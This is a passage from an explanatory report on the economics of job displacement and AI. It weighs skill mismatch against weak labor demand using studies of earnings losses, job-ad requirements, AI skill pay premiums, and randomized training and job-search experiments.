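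To measure technological change, they calculated how much the share of online job advertisements listing computer or software skills grew in each occupation between 2007 and 2017. Architects had the largest increase. They then matched these figures to the Displaced Worker Supplement, a government survey of recent job loss. The survey records people's occupations before and after the job loss, which earnings records generally do not.

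The *Online Appendix* (Braxton and Taska, 2022) gives results for 6,742 displaced workers. Workers from occupations where computer requirements grew by one standard deviation more earned about 3.4 percent less after losing their jobs. The effect was almost the same for younger and older workers, for men and women, and for people with more and less education. A rise in demand for social or manual skills had no clear effect.

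Several details point to skill mismatch. Among people who changed occupation, nearly 80 percent of those from the fastest-changing occupations moved to one with lower computer requirements, compared with 30 percent of those from the slowest-changing. The fast-changing occupations' share of employment held steady, and their pay rose faster. Employers still wanted architects who could use the new software.

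The effect was also as large for people who found work within seven weeks as for those who took longer. Seven weeks is too short for most skills to become outdated, so Braxton and Taska conclude that these workers had already fallen behind in their previous jobs. If they are right, a worker can have outdated skills for years without losing pay, until a layoff forces them to apply to another employer.

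The 45 percent figure is less certain than the pattern behind it. An earlier version of the paper, in Braxton (2020), *Essays on Macroeconomics and Labor Economics*, put it at about 50 percent. That version used a labor market model to calculate how much smaller the losses would be without technological change. The model attributed all the remaining losses to skills specific to the old occupation and none to pay that depended on the employer.

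Rising requirements may also partly reflect a shortage of jobs. The period from 2007 to 2017 includes the Great Recession, when employers had many applicants and could ask for more. The finding also may not apply to AI. Computers changed what architects needed to know without reducing their share of jobs, whereas AI could do both.

### Can both results be right?

The two results are compatible because they answer different questions. Davis and von Wachter compare similar workers who lost their jobs in different years, while Braxton and Taska compare workers who lost jobs in different occupations. Skills can matter a great deal among workers laid off in the same year, even if a recession makes everyone's losses larger.

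The causes can also make each other worse. Imagine a clerk who doesn't know the software that insurers now use:

| | Plenty of jobs | Few jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the software | Loses $5,000 a year | Loses $8,000 a year |
| Doesn't know it | Loses $8,000 a year | Loses $20,000 a year |

If the clerk loses the job in a slump, either learning the software or a better job market would cut the loss from $20,000 to $8,000. Lack of skill and the slump therefore each account for 60 percent of the loss. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because both include the same $9,000, which is lost only when the two problems occur together.

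There is some evidence of such a combination. Braxton describes research by Christopher Huckfeldt, who found that people displaced in recessions are more likely to change occupation and to end up in a lower-paying one. Huckfeldt attributes this to employers setting higher hiring standards in a slump than in a boom.

So even if skills explain 45 percent of losses, the state of the market could explain more than 55 percent, and training might remove less than 45 percent of unemployment. If there are too few jobs, a clerk who learns the software may get a better job by moving ahead of someone else, as in the town of 100 people.

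Losses in the Displaced Worker Supplement are not directly comparable to those in the Social Security data either. The supplement depends on people's memories and has no comparison group of people who kept their jobs. Davis and von Wachter note that it tends to show smaller losses than earnings records do. The 45 percent that Braxton and Taska explain is therefore a share of the losses measured in the supplement, not of the lifetime losses in the Social Security data.

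### Pay that came with the employer

The clerk in the table loses $5,000 even with the software skill and plenty of jobs, possibly because the old employer paid more than others for the same work. If an insurer pays clerks $30 an hour and most other firms pay $27, a clerk who moves to one of those firms earns $3 an hour less without having lost any skill.

Firms may pay such a premium to keep staff from leaving, because a union negotiated it, or because pay rises with years of service. Losing the premium is neither a skill mismatch nor a shortage of jobs. A course in office software won't restore it, and more spending helps only if it leads high-paying firms to hire.

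In the United States, losing an employer's pay premium seems to explain less than half of displaced workers' earnings losses overall, but about half for people who lose manufacturing jobs. Carrington and Fallick (2017) warn in *Why Do Earnings Fall with Job Displacement* that policy discussions often attribute the losses to lost job-specific skills when there are other credible explanations.

A worker may also have changed jobs several times before finding an employer that makes unusually good use of their abilities, and may need years to find another after a layoff. Davis and von Wachter tested a model in which displaced workers start again in poorly paid jobs and gradually move up. It produced less than a quarter of the earnings losses in the data, so slow progress back to a good job is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

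A pay cut alone is not enough to diagnose why a worker was unemployed. A laid-off programmer who takes a job at two-thirds of the old salary may have outdated skills, be entering a weak market, or have left a technology company that paid unusually well.

### Occupations in decline

Technology often shrinks an occupation slowly, unlike a sudden mass layoff. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* examines what happened to Swedish workers when technology greatly reduced demand for their occupations. Between 1986 and 2013, they lost about 2 to 5 percent of average total earnings compared with similar workers. Those who had been among the lowest paid in their occupation lost considerably more.

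The men in Davis and von Wachter's study lost about 12 percent of what they would otherwise have earned over 20 years. It makes sense that this loss is larger than the Swedish one, though the two figures come from different countries and methods. When an occupation shrinks gradually, some people keep their jobs, some retire, and others leave when they find something suitable. The Swedish average includes all of them, whereas the American one covers only men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs. If AI reduces employment mainly through slower hiring, people who already have jobs may have losses closer to the Swedish average, while newcomers lose out in ways that neither study measures.

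In *Technology and Labor Displacement*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues compared the text of patents with descriptions of job tasks to separate labor-saving technology from technology that helps people do their work. Labor-saving technology was followed by lower earnings and more job loss among workers of all kinds. The other kind was followed by losses mainly among older or highly paid workers, although total employment and pay in the affected occupations rose.

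If experienced workers' earnings fall while employment in their occupation grows, employers want the work done but value different skills. If earnings fall for everyone in the occupation, employers more likely need fewer people in it. Experienced workers' earnings fall in both cases, so researchers also need the occupation's total employment to tell the cases apart, and total employment across the economy to learn whether other occupations added enough jobs to offset any loss.

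The occupation laid-off workers move to is weaker evidence about their skills. The economist Bana points out that changing occupation is a result of the job search. A bookkeeper may become a shop assistant because bookkeeping jobs now require unfamiliar software, or because there are hardly any bookkeeping jobs. Bana instead relates displaced workers' outcomes to how fast their old occupation was growing, which no individual worker's search can affect.

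### Who is best placed to cope

AI exposure scores don't measure how well someone would manage after losing a job. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement*, try to measure this with an index of *adaptive capacity*, a worker's means of coping with job loss. The index covers 356 occupations that make up 95.9 percent of the US workforce and has four equally weighted components.

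**Savings** are the occupation's median wealth, excluding homes, vehicles and businesses, minus unsecured debt. People with savings can search for longer and cut their spending less. There is less evidence that savings lead to better jobs. In one study that Manning and Aguirre cite, severance pay worth two months' earnings lengthened searches but did not noticeably raise later wages. Savings may still help people change industry. *Liquidity and Labor Reallocation in an Uneven Economy* (Soenarjo, 2024) found that an extra $10 a week in unemployment benefits made displaced workers in Washington State half a percentage point more likely to do so. Those who changed industry initially earned 10 percentage points less than those who stayed, but earned more than them within two years.

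The **age** measure is the share of workers aged 55 or over. Henry Farber found that displaced Americans aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to be working again than those aged 35 to 44.

**Density** is the number of workers per square mile where people in the occupation live. Swedish workers in sparsely populated places lost substantially more after a layoff than those in dense ones, even after researchers accounted for many other differences.

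**Skill transferability** measures how similar an occupation is to all the others in its skills and activities. For each occupation, the formula is:

transferability = Σ(jobs × similarity × (1 + growth)) / Σ(jobs × (1 + growth))

The sums run over possible destination occupations, and growth comes from the official employment projection for 2024 to 2034, so large and growing occupations count for more. Research that Manning and Aguirre review links a 10-point increase in transferability to losses that are 1 to 4 percent smaller. However, the formula counts existing jobs rather than vacancies, so an occupation can score well because it resembles millions of jobs that are already filled. And if AI can do one kind of office work, it can probably do similar kinds, so the occupations a displaced worker could most easily move into may be shrinking too.

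The evidence is mixed on whether better-educated workers lose more after a layoff. One American study found that displaced workers with a bachelor's degree took wage cuts of 20 percent, compared with 3 percent for those who had not finished high school. A Swedish study found smaller losses among the better educated.

#### Exposed and poorly placed

Workers in occupations more exposed to AI tend to be better able to adapt to job loss (a correlation of 0.5), mainly because they have more savings and live in more densely populated places. Of the 37.1 million people in the most exposed quarter of jobs, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt, such as web developers and financial analysts. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2 percent of the workforce, are in the bottom quarter for capacity to adapt. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers’ capacity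 to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, report that 86 percent of this last group are women.

About 5 million of the 6.1 million are in three occupations: general office clerks, secretaries and medical secretaries. The total is therefore sensitive to the cutoff. General office clerks are at the 22nd percentile and medical secretaries at the 23rd. On the published scores, using the bottom fifth instead of the bottom quarter would reduce the number from 6.1 million to about 2.3 million. The index also assigns every worker the average for their occupation, although one secretary may have large savings and another none.

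The highest shares of these workers are in college towns and state capitals such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Springfield, Illinois, where universities and government offices employ many administrative staff. But the share varies little between places. In 90 percent of areas, it is between 3.1 and 5.2 percent of workers.

#### A ranking, not a forecast

The index can help a government decide whom to help first, but it can't show how many people will need help. Scores are percentiles, so a quarter of workers are always in the bottom quarter, however many vacancies employers have. Skills and age affect how soon a person is hired relative to other applicants, and savings affect how long they can afford to wait, but none of these shows how many people are waiting for jobs.

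Even the ranking can depend on the job market. The table shows Davis and von Wachter's estimates of earnings losses for men of different ages, as a share of what they would otherwise have earned.

| Age when the job ended | Lost in an expansion | Lost in a recession |
|---|---|---|
| 21–30 | 7.8% | 22.0% |
| 31–40 | 6.5% | 16.0% |
| 41–50 | 15.1% | 21.9% |
| 51–60 | 23.1% | 31.1% |

The estimates cover 20 years for the two younger groups, 15 for men in their forties and 10 for those in their fifties. Men in their forties lost about twice as large a share as men in their twenties in an expansion, but the same share in a recession. Being young therefore protects workers much less when jobs are scarce. An index that counts only older workers as vulnerable would not capture this, though Manning and Aguirre also test a version that includes the share of workers under 25.

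Web developers and software testers are near the top of the index, yet Ahn and Carollo found that job-finding had fallen most in the group of exposed, AI-adopting jobs that includes software developers. Their high capacity may make a long search easier for them than for a secretary, but it has not led employers to hire them quickly.

Manning and Aguirre recognize that the ranking could change if many workers were laid off at once. Their evidence comes from layoffs that were small compared with the labor market. If many clerks moved into child care at once, jobs there would become harder to get for everyone, including people whose own work AI can't do.

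### What the records leave out

Researchers cannot yet fully repeat these studies for AI, because the losses can last twenty years and someone who lost a job to AI in 2024 has had only about two years to recover.

Studies of displaced workers may also cover the wrong people. Since 2022, workers exposed to AI have had more trouble finding jobs but have hardly become more likely to lose them. A graduate whom an insurer never hires has no previous salary to compare with later earnings, so these studies can't include them. Davis and von Wachter's main sample is restricted by tenure and firm size, and covers only about a third of male workers aged 50 or younger in the industries they studied.

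In Ahn and Carollo's recent data, people from more exposed occupations who changed jobs got larger raises, while those in industries that had adopted more AI got smaller ones. But many people change jobs by choice, often because they have a better offer, so their raises are weak evidence of how much pay workers lose after a layoff.

Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* lists what is missing from US government data. The Census Bureau can follow workers from one employer to the next through wage records, with a delay of four to six months. These records don't include occupations, so researchers can't tell an insurer's claims clerks from its cleaners. Most sources also omit hours worked, which makes it hard to tell a lower hourly wage from a shorter week. Some states have begun to collect job titles and hours.

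Larger employers must give advance notice of mass layoffs to the workers affected and to state and local governments, but the federal government doesn't receive this information. The notices don't cover small firms, remote workers or independent contractors. The Displaced Worker Supplement records occupations, but it can't be used to track the same people's earnings for many years.

The Census Bureau also asks firms whether they use AI. It doesn't link the answers to its wage records, so researchers can't use them to compare people who leave firms that adopt AI with people who leave other firms. Linking the two would be a large improvement, especially if the survey also asked how firms use AI. Researchers would still need workers' occupations to check for outdated skills, and sales figures to check whether a firm cut jobs because it was losing customers.

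## What employers' requirements and pay show

Economists can look for a skill shortage in the pay employers offer and the qualifications they ask for. Records of laid-off workers show what people earn after losing a job, but not whether employers were short of their skills. Employers who can't find enough people with a skill should raise pay for it, and there was little sign of this after 2008. Today employers pay more for AI skills, but they ask for them in only a few percent of job advertisements. Job requirements are less reliable evidence than pay, because employers become choosier when many people apply.

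### The pay test

Suppose insurers can't find enough clerks who can check an AI's decisions. One insurer offers $33 an hour instead of $30 and hires a clerk away from a rival. The rival then raises its own pay, and soon pay for this skill has risen faster than other pay. Jesse Rothstein applied this test after the financial crisis. If employers report a shortage while pay stays flat, they most likely want more skilled people at the current pay.

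But pay can also stay flat when a skill has become more valuable, because many employers have some power over wages. Suppose a factory employs ten machinists at $30 an hour and could attract an eleventh for $32. If it has to pay all of them the same, hiring the eleventh adds $52 an hour to its wage bill, which is $32 for the new machinist plus a $2 raise for each of the other ten. New orders might raise an eleventh machinist's value to the factory from $40 to $50 an hour, but that is still less than $52, so the factory would leave pay at $30. Its manager could truthfully report that nobody suitable will take the job at that wage, but this isn't a skill mismatch, since a qualified machinist is available for $32.

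Pay also adjusts slowly where employers set it once a year or by union contract. Even when employers raise it, they may not fill many jobs at first. Burke, Modestino and colleagues point out in *No Longer Qualified?* (2019) that when demand for a scarce skill rises suddenly, people need time to learn it. Until they do, firms can only hire skilled workers away from each other.

A firm may be unable to raise pay if the market for its product is weak. A parts maker that competes with cheap imports may lose money on a machinist who costs $35 an hour, so it offers $30 and the job stays open. Training more machinists would help this firm only if they accepted the wage it can afford.

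Average pay can also rise without a shortage. Suppose an office has five juniors who earn $50,000 and five seniors who earn $100,000, for an average of $75,000. If two juniors leave and the office doesn't replace them, average pay rises by 8 percent, to $81,250, although nobody has had a raise. Employers have been hiring fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI, so average pay in those jobs could rise for this reason alone. Researchers can avoid this problem by tracking pay for the same people or for identical jobs.

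### What employers mean by a shortage

In 2011, 74 percent of manufacturers told the National Association of Manufacturers and the consulting firm Deloitte that a lack of skilled production workers had significantly hurt their ability to expand or become more productive. Paul Osterman and Andrew Weaver checked such claims in 2012 and 2013 with a nationally representative survey of factories, described in the Economic Policy Institute's *Why Claims of Skills Shortages in Manufacturing Are Overblown*. Besides asking for managers' opinions, they asked how many production jobs were vacant and for how long.

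| Osterman and Weaver's measure | Share of factories |
|---|---|
| Had any vacancies | 35% |
| Had vacancies that had been open for at least three months | 24% |
| Had such long vacancies in more than 5% of core production jobs | 16% |
| Had ever cut production because they couldn't fill a production job | 15% |
| Called lack of skilled workers a major obstacle to financial success | 16% |

More managers named weak demand, taxes or regulation as a major obstacle than named a lack of skilled workers. The typical factory took four weeks to find a candidate and make an offer. Pay for production workers, including the best trained, had not risen as it would in a shortage.

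Osterman and Weaver note that all employers benefit if someone else pays to train future factory workers, so even those with no trouble hiring have a reason to complain about workers' skills. The factories' skill requirements were also modest. Only 38 percent required any math beyond fractions, and 7 percent required calculus or other advanced math.

A minority of factories did have difficulty hiring. Weaver and Osterman (2017), in *Skill Demands and Mismatch in U.S. Manufacturing*, found that long vacancies were more common where the work required higher-level math or reading, or highly specialized skills. They were no more common where it required computer skills, or at high-tech plants. According to *Skills and Skill Gaps in Manufacturing*, a book chapter based on the same survey, low wages also contributed to long vacancies. The share of factories that lacked skilled applicants may therefore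 be lower than the 16 to 24 percent that had long vacancies.

Unemployment was still between 7 and 8 percent at the time of the survey, and hiring is easier when so many people need work. The results are good evidence that skill mismatch did not cause high unemployment in manufacturing then. They don't show how hard it would be to staff a factory in a boom, or to find people for new kinds of office work.

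Complaints from other industries are not much better supported. Cappelli (2015), in *Skill Gaps, Skill Shortages, and Skill Mismatches*, reviewed a wide range of them and found little evidence of a general shortage. He thought it more common for American workers to have more education than their jobs need. When a manager reports a shortage, the firm cannot find the people it wants on the terms it offers. Bradley and Collins likewise caution in *Skills Gaps*, a review for Congress, that low pay or poor working conditions may explain some of the unfilled jobs that employers blame on a lack of skills.

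### Asking for more when applicants are plentiful

The firm may also be asking for more than the job needs. An employer with five applicants for a clerk's job can interview them all, but one with 200 needs a quick way to shorten the list and may consider only college graduates.

Burke and colleagues report that the share of job advertisements requiring a bachelor's degree rose by 10 percentage points during the Great Recession. Modestino, Shoag and Ballance (2020) found in *Upskilling* that education and experience requirements rose more in states and occupations where the number of available workers had grown more. The pattern held when they compared advertisements by the same firm for the same job title, so a change in which firms were hiring does not fully explain it.

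A weak local economy could have changed both the number of applicants and the work itself. Modestino and colleagues therefore also looked at troops returning from Iraq and Afghanistan, who added to the supply of workers for reasons unrelated to local employers' needs. Employers raised requirements more in the occupations that veterans tend to enter, according to Equitable Growth's *The U.S. job skills mismatch and up-skilling*. Modestino and colleagues estimate that the larger number of unemployed people explains 18 to 25 percent of the increase in requirements between 2007 and 2010. If that share also holds for degree requirements, the larger number of unemployed people accounts for about 2 points of the 10-point increase.

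Employers relaxed their requirements when applicants became scarcer. Modestino, Shoag and Ballance (2016) tested this in *Downskilling* with the boom in fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas. They studied local firms in other industries that sell their products elsewhere. The boom left these firms with fewer people to hire without affecting their sales or technology, and they asked for less education and experience.

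A slump can therefore look like a skill gap. *Upskilling* (2014), an earlier version of the paper, reports that from 2007 to 2012 unemployment rose by 6.4 percentage points among workers without a college education and by 2.3 points among those with one. Meanwhile, graduates' share of traditionally middle-skill jobs grew quickly. A laid-off clerk without a degree would have found more and more clerk advertisements requiring one, even where the work had not changed. In case A of the town of 100 people, employers could write their advertisements so that the ten people out of work did not qualify for any of the 90 jobs, but the town would still have ten fewer jobs than people.

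### Requirements that outlast the slump

Some employers kept their higher requirements for years. Hershbein and Kahn (2016), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, found that requirements rose more in the metropolitan areas that the Great Recession hit hardest, and the difference lasted until at least the end of 2015. Firms that raised their requirements more also tended to invest more in equipment. The increases were largest for routine office work, where pay also rose relative to other jobs.

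Hershbein and Kahn conclude that the recession sped up a change in how firms produce. Firms bought technology that replaced routine work and looked for more skilled people to work with it. Hershbein and Kahn think it unlikely that firms were merely taking advantage of a weak job market. Dutta writes in a summary for the Richmond Fed that they favor the explanation that the recession closed outdated firms and left more modern ones in business.

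Modestino and colleagues' findings are compatible with this, because an 18 to 25 percent share for plentiful applicants leaves most of the increase for other causes. Each explanation predicts something different:

| | Employers are choosier because many people apply | Employers have changed the work |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements once hiring recovers | Fall | Stay high |
| Pay for the required skills | Changes little | Rises |
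| Investment in new equipment | No particular link | Often rises too |

Burke and colleagues studied 159 million job advertisements from 2007 to 2017 and found that employers raised education requirements only temporarily in occupations that mostly employed people without degrees. The increases lasted in occupations that often employed graduates. Employers also enforced the higher requirements in these occupations, since new hires were better educated relative to existing staff than before. Pay rose quickly in some of these occupations but not all.

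Mismatch followed the same pattern. Burke and colleagues, using a method based on the mismatch index of Şahin and colleagues, found that mismatch had largely disappeared in low- and middle-skill work by 2017 but kept growing in high-skill work during the recovery. A slump can therefore create a real skill gap. People lose their jobs, firms reorganize while business is slow, and when hiring resumes, the old jobs require software the former staff never used. Hershbein and Kahn, quoted in the Upjohn Institute's *Do recessions accelerate the adoption of technology and offshoring?*, warn that many people's skills can lose value at the same time because such changes are concentrated in recessions.

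The new skill gap was not large enough to keep unemployment high, though it may have pushed some people into worse-paid work.

### Demand and pay for AI skills

*Pay and Beyond* (Castaneda, Bone and Stephany, 2025; updated October 2026) covers about ten million US job advertisements from 2018 to 2025. It classifies a job as AI-related if the employer listed at least one of 279 AI skills. Before late 2022, between 1 and 1.5 percent of advertisements met this definition. By the end of 2025, nearly 3.5 percent did, and the pay premium for these jobs had risen to almost 30 percent.

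A rising premium for a skill in growing demand matches what the pay test predicts when the skill is scarce. But the 30 percent premium probably overstates the skill's own value. For this estimate, Castaneda and colleagues list adjustments for industry, state, date, education and experience, but not for occupation. The estimate may therefore compare a bank's machine learning engineer with an auditor who has a similar degree, though engineers might earn more even without AI skills. Also, only about 36 percent of the advertisements gave a salary.

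Part of the premium may also come from the employer. *The Demand for AI Skills in the Labor Market*, which covers 2010 to 2019, reports that firms with a high share of AI vacancies also offered higher pay for jobs that did not require AI skills. A British study that Castaneda and colleagues cite found a premium of only about 9 percent for AI and cybersecurity skills.

Even if the whole premium reflects scarcity, the shortage affects few jobs. If 3.5 percent of the 7.7 million US vacancies in October 2026 required AI skills, there were about 270,000 such jobs, enough for about 4 percent of the roughly 6.9 million unemployed people. The share of vacancies requiring AI skills has probably grown since 2025, and some employers may expect these skills without listing them. But there would have to be many times more such jobs for the shortage to explain most unemployment.

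Pay in the much larger group of jobs exposed to AI shows no sign of a shortage of workers. Base pay has not diverged between more and less exposed occupations. Workers in exposed occupations used to get larger raises than other workers, but Ahn and Carollo found that this lead has shrunk. Employers seem to be competing for a small number of AI specialists, while their need for other office workers has stayed the same or fallen.

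### What an AI skill does for an applicant

AI skills may still help an individual find work. Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026) tested this in *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* with 1,725 recruiters, mostly in Britain and the United States. The recruiters saw pairs of invented résumés for an office assistant, a graphic designer or a software engineer, and chose which candidate to invite for an interview. The researchers randomly chose which résumés mentioned AI skills, so any effect could not come from the ambition or good schooling that often goes with such skills in real life.

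Mentioning AI skills raised a candidate's chance of being chosen by 8 to 15 percentage points. A certificate usually added little beyond listing the skills, though a university certificate raised the chances of office assistants without a degree by up to 25 points. AI skills also made up for some or all of the disadvantage of being older or less educated. Recruiters who often used AI valued the skills more.

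The experiment is good evidence that AI skills help applicants get chosen over others, but it could not show whether those skills lead to more hiring, because recruiters had to choose one candidate from each pair. Two equally good candidates would each be chosen about half the time, so if AI skills raise one candidate's chance to 64 percent, the other's falls to 36 percent. The advantage might also shrink once most applicants list AI skills, particularly since recruiters gave so much credit to unverified claims.

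### Rewriting jobs around AI

Employers can also change what a job involves without asking for AI skills by name. An insurer might still advertise for a claims clerk but drop "summarize claims" from the duties and add "visit customers after a flood". Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, looked for such changes in 9.4 million US job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025. They used a language model to list the tasks in each advertisement and estimate which ones AI could greatly speed up.

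From the third quarter of 2023, advertised jobs contained fewer tasks exposed to AI than before. About 52 percent of the decline came from the most exposed jobs making up a smaller share of advertisements. Another 39 percent came from changes to the tasks within the same kind of job, and the rest came from the two changes combined. For senior positions, employers mainly changed which jobs they advertised, while for junior positions they also changed many of the tasks.

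Weaker demand for the work explains the shift away from exposed jobs more easily than a lack of skill does, though the shift could have begun for reasons other than AI. Rewritten jobs could lead to a skill mismatch if applicants cannot do the new tasks. For example, talking to flood victims takes different abilities from summarizing their claims. But a changed list of duties does not show that employers have trouble finding people for them. Average exposure also partly recovered after 2023, while AI kept improving, so employers have not simply been moving tasks from people to AI.

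*How AI reshapes skill demand in European firms* (2026), from the Luxembourg research institute LISER, found that advertisements for jobs exposed to AI increased in Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg between 2018 and 2023. The data end before firms could use the far more capable AI of later years.

### Fewer openings and higher requirements for young adults

If employers hire less and also raise their requirements, young people are the most likely to be hurt, because many are looking for a first job. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) describes a "low-hire, low-fire" market in which firms keep their staff but advertise few new jobs, and sometimes don't replace people who retire.

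In a companion study, William Rodgers and Alice Kassens of the St. Louis Fed tried to separate the effect of fewer job openings from that of higher requirements. Between April 2023 and December 2025, unemployment among people aged 18 to 24 rose by 3.5 percentage points, and the share with a job fell by 2.2 points. Rodgers and Kassens compared states and months that differed in job openings, demand for AI skills and three other factors. They consider the fall in openings the main cause, but estimate that growing demand for AI skills explains about a third of the rise in unemployment and 45 percent of the fall in the share with jobs. They think this is because employers now expect more from beginners.

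They made the same calculation for people who had just entered the labor market. The table shows changes in the unemployment rate, in percentage points.

| New entrants | Actual change | Due to fewer openings | Due to demand for AI skills | Due to fewer manufacturing jobs | Due to the other two factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No more than a high school diploma | +0.2 | +1.2 | +0.2 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
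| Black, no more than a high school diploma | +12.8 | +3.0 | +1.4 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Recent college graduates | +2.0 | +2.2 | +1.7 | −1.6 | −0.1 |

Demand for AI skills appears to matter most for recent graduates, which makes sense because they apply for the jobs most likely to require such skills. But the estimates for graduates are hard to trust. Fewer openings and demand for AI skills together predict a 3.9-point increase in unemployment, about twice the actual increase. The total comes close to the actual figure only because it includes an estimated 1.6-point reduction from the loss of manufacturing jobs. There is no obvious reason why factory closures would help graduates find work. More likely, several trends occurred at the same time after 2023, and the method could not separate their effects. For Black entrants without a college education, all five factors together explain only about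 a third of a very large increase in unemployment.

The link to higher requirements is also indirect. Rodgers and Kassens measured demand for AI skills from job advertisements. An advertisement for a machine learning engineer adds to that measure but doesn't make a junior accountant's job any harder to get. States where employers want more AI skills may also be states where firms use AI to do beginners' work. If so, young people there would have trouble because demand for human labor fell, but the calculation would still count that trouble as an effect of demand for AI skills.

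Even if employers expect more of beginners, a shortage of openings may be the reason. With 200 applicants for a junior position, a firm can insist on experience with AI tools, just as firms insisted on degrees in 2010. Stronger hiring would help show whether the shortage is the cause. If employers then stopped asking beginners for AI skills, the requirement was mostly a way to shorten the list of applicants. If they kept asking and paid more to get those skills, the work has probably changed, and young people without the skills would have trouble even in a better job market.

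## What experiments with training and job search show

Researchers can test directly whether people are out of work because they lack skills by training some of them and seeing whether they get jobs. If researchers choose the trainees at random, the trainees are like the others on average, so any later difference is due to the training. But a good result doesn't prove that there was a skill gap, because the trainees may only have moved ahead of others in the hiring queue, as in case A. An experiment in France that checked for this found that job-search help benefited participants partly at the expense of other job seekers, mainly where jobs were scarce. The main US training trials did not check whether trainees gained at other job seekers' expense.

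### Gains that cancel out

In a hypothetical experiment, three similar towns each have 100 job seekers. One town has no training program. In each of the other two, a program trains 50 people chosen at random.

| | Trained people hired | Others hired | Total hired | Gap in hiring rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No program | – | 40 of 100 | 40 | – |
| Program, but no additional jobs | 24 of 50 | 16 of 50 | 40 | 16 points |
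| Program, and employers add jobs | 24 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 44 | 8 points |

In the town with no additional jobs, 48 percent of trained people find work, compared with 32 percent of the others. Researchers who studied only this town would report a gain of 16 percentage points, although the program has not raised employment. Half of the gap comes from the trainees' better chances of finding work and half from the others' worse chances. In the town where employers add jobs, four more people are working, but the measured gap is only half as large.

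To tell these cases apart, researchers need many places, including some without the program, because two towns can differ for reasons unrelated to training. They can then randomly vary the share of job seekers trained in each place. If trainees displace others, untrained people should do worse where the program trains more of their competitors.

The effect on the overall hiring rate is:

change in hiring rate = P × gap + spillover

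A training program's effect on the employment rate of all job seekers in a place is P × gap + spillover. P is the share of job seekers trained. The gap is the difference in employment rates between trained and untrained people in the same place, and the spillover is the difference between untrained people there and people in places without a program. Suppose half of job seekers are trained. If the gap is 16 points and the spillover is −8 points, the overall effect is 0.5 × 16 − 8 = 0, so there are no additional jobs. If the gap is 8 points and there is no spillover, the overall effect is 0.5 × 8 + 0 = 4 points, and there are additional jobs. An ordinary trial measures only the gap, so it would find a larger effect in the first case than in the second.

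### Job-search help for French graduates

Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, used this design in 235 local labor markets in France. The program was for people under 30 with at least a two-year college degree who had been looking for work for about six months or more. Private agencies gave each participant a counselor, who was supposed to meet them weekly and look for suitable openings. An agency could earn up to €2,100 per person, but received three-quarters of its fee only if the person found a job lasting at least six months and stayed employed.

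The researchers sorted the 235 places into groups of five similar ones. Within each group, they randomly assigned each place a different share of eligible job seekers to be offered the program: 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent. They chose those job seekers at random. About a third of those offered the program enrolled.

The table shows percentage-point differences in the share of people with a stable job after eight months. It covers the 11,806 people who had not reported having a job at the start. The "weak markets" figures cover people in places with above-median unemployment who became eligible between April and July 2008, as a recession was starting.

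| | All markets | Weak markets | Other markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| People offered help, compared with others in the same places | +2.5 | +6.6 | +1.5 |
| People not offered help, compared with places without the program | −2.1 | −7.7 | −0.9 |
| People offered help, compared with places without the program | +0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

In weak job markets, people who were offered the program did no better than people in places without it, while people in the same places who got no offer did much worse. Comparing people only within the same places would therefore have made the program look most successful in weak markets. In other markets, none of the differences was large enough to rule out chance.

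Crépon and colleagues found that participants displaced other job seekers most when employers wanted few workers. This supports Michaillat's model of job rationing, which predicts the same pattern. The usual search-and-matching model predicts no displacement, because employers open more jobs when people search more effectively. If the number of jobs were completely fixed, other people would lose as much as participants gained in every market.

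Taking part in the program, as opposed to receiving an offer, led an estimated 36 of every 1,000 participants to find stable jobs. But for every 1,000 participants, about 2,300 eligible people in the same places did not take part, and 48 of them lost out on a stable job. The estimates are too imprecise to show that the program reduced employment, but they provide no evidence that it increased it. Ignoring the losses among non-participants would have suggested that spending €100,000 helped about ten more people find work. The participants' advantage over others was also gone within a year, so finding a job sooner did not improve their later prospects.

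The loss among people not offered help was 1.2 points where a quarter of eligible people got offers, 2.6 where half did, and 3.9 where three-quarters did. The loss was expected to grow as more people got offers, but chance could explain this pattern. The losses were clear only among men, a result the researchers did not expect and could not fully explain. Where everyone eligible got an offer, the share with stable jobs was 2 points higher than in places without the program. This difference could also be due to chance, or participants could have taken jobs from older or less educated people, whom the study did not follow.

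The program also taught few new skills. Counseling can help a graduate reach an existing vacancy sooner, but training may enable someone to fill a vacancy that would otherwise stay open, so it could displace fewer people. However, Crépon and colleagues cite a nonrandomized study of French job training in which trainees gained less where a larger share of job seekers had been trained. They also cite signs of large losses to nonparticipants from a Danish job-search program, but no significant losses from a British one. Displacement is therefore possible, but researchers have to measure it in each case.

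### Training for better-paid sectors

The most successful US training programs prepare people for a particular sector, such as health care or information technology. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviews four randomized evaluations of such programs, which served mostly low-income people without college degrees. The table shows the three evaluations with long-term results.

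| Program | Training | Latest measured gain in earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Year Up | Six months of classes and a six-month internship for young adults, mainly in information technology and business | 34% in year 5 |
| WorkAdvance | Usually a few weeks or months of training in fields such as information technology, health care or transportation | 12% in about year 6 |
| Project Quest | One to three years of support through community college courses in health care | 15% in year 11 |

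These are large gains for job training, and they have lasted. They came mostly from better-paid jobs. WorkAdvance raised annual earnings by 13 percent in the second and third years, but it raised the number of quarters in which people worked by only 5 percent. Two years after the random draw, 45 percent of people offered the program were working, or had last worked, in the sector it trained for, compared with 21 percent of the control group.

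The early gains in employment had faded by the third year at Year Up and by the fifth or sixth at WorkAdvance. Project Quest had little lasting effect on whether people worked. So the training helped people into better jobs, but most of them would eventually have found some kind of work without it. That makes these trials better evidence about low pay than about unemployment.

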